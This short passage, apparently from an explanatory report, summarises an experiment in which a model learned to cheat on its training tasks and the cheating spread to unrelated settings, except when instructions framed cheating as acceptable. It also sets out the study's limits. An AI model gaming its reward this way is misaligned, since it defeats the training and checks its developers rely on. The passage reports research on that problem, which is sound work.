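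The reward was only part of the cause. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other settings. The experiment shows that a wrong reward can affect a model's behaviour far from the original task. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.
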